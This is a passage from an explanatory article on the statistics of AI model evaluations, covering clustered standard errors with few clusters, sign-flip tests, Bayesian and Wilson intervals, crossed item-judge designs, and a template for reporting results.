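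UK AISI developed HiBayES, a framework for analysing evaluations with such models. It covers both question-and-answer benchmarks and agent tests, and is meant to work even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. It also includes formal model comparisons, so an evaluator can check, for example, whether adding a level for sources improves the fit. These comparisons can't detect a level that nobody recorded, such as the template each item came from.

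### Too few clusters

All of these methods become less reliable when there are few units at the top level. The problem is easiest to see with the clustered standard error. If clusters are of equal size and their averages follow a bell curve, an interval of 1.96 clustered standard errors either side contains the true value less often than it should:

| Clusters | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
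| How often the "95%" interval is right | 60% | 75% | 85% | 90% | 93% | 94% |
| Correct multiplier for cluster averages | 12.7 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

With only a few clusters, the estimate of how much clusters vary is poor and often too low. The usual correction is to multiply the standard error computed from the cluster averages by a value from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, shown in the last row. For the four passages, the multiplier is 3.2 and the interval extends 68 points either side of 50%, which is wider than the whole scale. If one or two clusters are much larger than the others, even the t multiplier can be too small for a clustered standard error.

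A sign-flip test is another option for comparing two models. If the models are equally good, the difference on each source could just as easily have gone the other way. The evaluator recalculates the average difference with every combination of plus and minus signs, then checks how extreme the observed average is among the results. Five sources give only 32 combinations, so the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 2/32, or about 0.06, even if one model wins on all five.

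Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 20,000 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and counted how often the intervals from several methods contained the true success rate. Even with 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also did badly on small evaluations. Bayesian intervals did well, as did the Wilson interval, a formula for proportions that most statistics software includes. If a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the usual interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

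When the simulated questions came in clusters, the clustered standard error was also unreliable on small data sets. Of the methods compared, only a Bayesian model with a level for clusters produced intervals that, at every data set size, contained the true value about as often as they should. The comparison didn't include the t multiplier, so it doesn't show how much that would help.

The Bayesian model had an advantage in this test because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true values from the same distributions that it used as its prior. They report that Bayesian intervals usually still did at least as well as the standard ones when the true success rates came from a different distribution. But the prior for clustering needs care because it favours high intraclass correlations. It gives each cluster's success rate a beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ), where θ is the overall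 rate, which makes the intraclass correlation ρ equal to 1/(1 + d). Their prior for d has a median of about 0.7, so the median of ρ is about 0.59, and the chance that ρ is under 0.1 is about 1 in 8,000.

That may be reasonable for variants of a template, but the median ρ between bugs from the same repository in SWE-bench Verified was 0.034. With a dozen repositories, this prior could make the interval much too wide. An evaluator should choose a prior that fits earlier results on similar items, and report how the interval changes with a different prior.

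No method can produce a valid interval for new sources from a single source. The clustered formula gives a standard error of zero, because the deviations from the average add up to zero. The standard deviation of one source average is undefined, and a bootstrap of sources draws the same source every time. A mixed model cannot separate the effect of an unusually easy source from that of an unusually good AI model. A Bayesian model will still produce an interval, but its width depends on the evaluator's assumptions about the variation between sources, since the data contain no information about that variation.

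When a study tests a training method with one model in each arm, any interval for the method depends on other studies' estimates of the variation between training runs.

### Items that meet several models and judges

In nested data, each item belongs to one source. But the factors are often crossed, with every model answering every item and every judge scoring every answer. Crossed data have no single unit to average to, because averaging by item hides the differences between judges and averaging by judge hides the differences between items. Clark described the same problem in experiments that cross people with words.

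The two-way clustered standard error combines both. The evaluator calculates the variance of the average three times, first with the scores clustered by item, then clustered by judge, and finally with every verdict treated as independent. The combined variance is

V_item + V_judge − V_verdict.

The last term is subtracted because the first two both include the independent noise in each verdict. Suppose four judges each score a model's answers to 100 items, and the three standard errors are 3.3, 4.1 and 2.2 points. The combined standard error is √(3.3² + 4.1² − 2.2²), or 4.8 points. But four judges are too few for this estimate to be reliable. It may be better to treat the judges as fixed, report each one's result, and limit the claim to those judges.

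Crossed mixed models are more flexible, but the evaluator still has to decide which factors are random. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) had several language models answer the same yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers. Its statistical model treats the papers as random and the questions as fixed, so its conclusions extend to other papers but not to other questions. It found no evidence that four of the language models differed from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. However, the statistical model gives each paper only one random effect, shared by all the language models and questions. If some language models do better on particular kinds of paper, the differences between them are less certain than this analysis implies.

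When more than one judge scores each answer, a full statistical model would include effects for items, judges, and each pairing of AI model, item and judge. Few evaluations have enough data to estimate all of these. Otherwise, evaluators should keep the effects that could change the claimed comparison, such as a judge favouring one AI model, and can drop those that cancel out, such as a judge being equally strict with all of them.

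### A reporting template

Miller suggests printing the number of clusters next to the number of questions, with the standard error in parentheses under each score. For comparisons, Miller recommends reporting the difference between the models' scores, its standard error and confidence interval, and the correlation between the scores. The template below, filled in for the example with 10,000 responses, adds the target of inference and the other levels.

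| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Target of inference | This model's success rate on new scenarios of the same kind |
| Experimental unit | Scenario template |
| Counts at every level | 50 templates, 200 items, 1,000 prompts, 10,000 runs |
| How the units were chosen | Written for this test to a common brief; not a random sample |
| Held fixed | One trained model, one judge, one harness |
| Estimate and standard error | 50% (3.05 points) |
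| 95% interval and method | 44% to 56%, from 50 template averages, t distribution with 49 degrees of freedom |
| Variation left out | Other judges, other harnesses, retraining |
| Comparisons with other models | None |

An evaluator with room for only one sentence could write: "The model succeeded in 50% of runs (95% interval for new scenarios: 44% to 56%; 50 scenario templates, 10,000 runs)."
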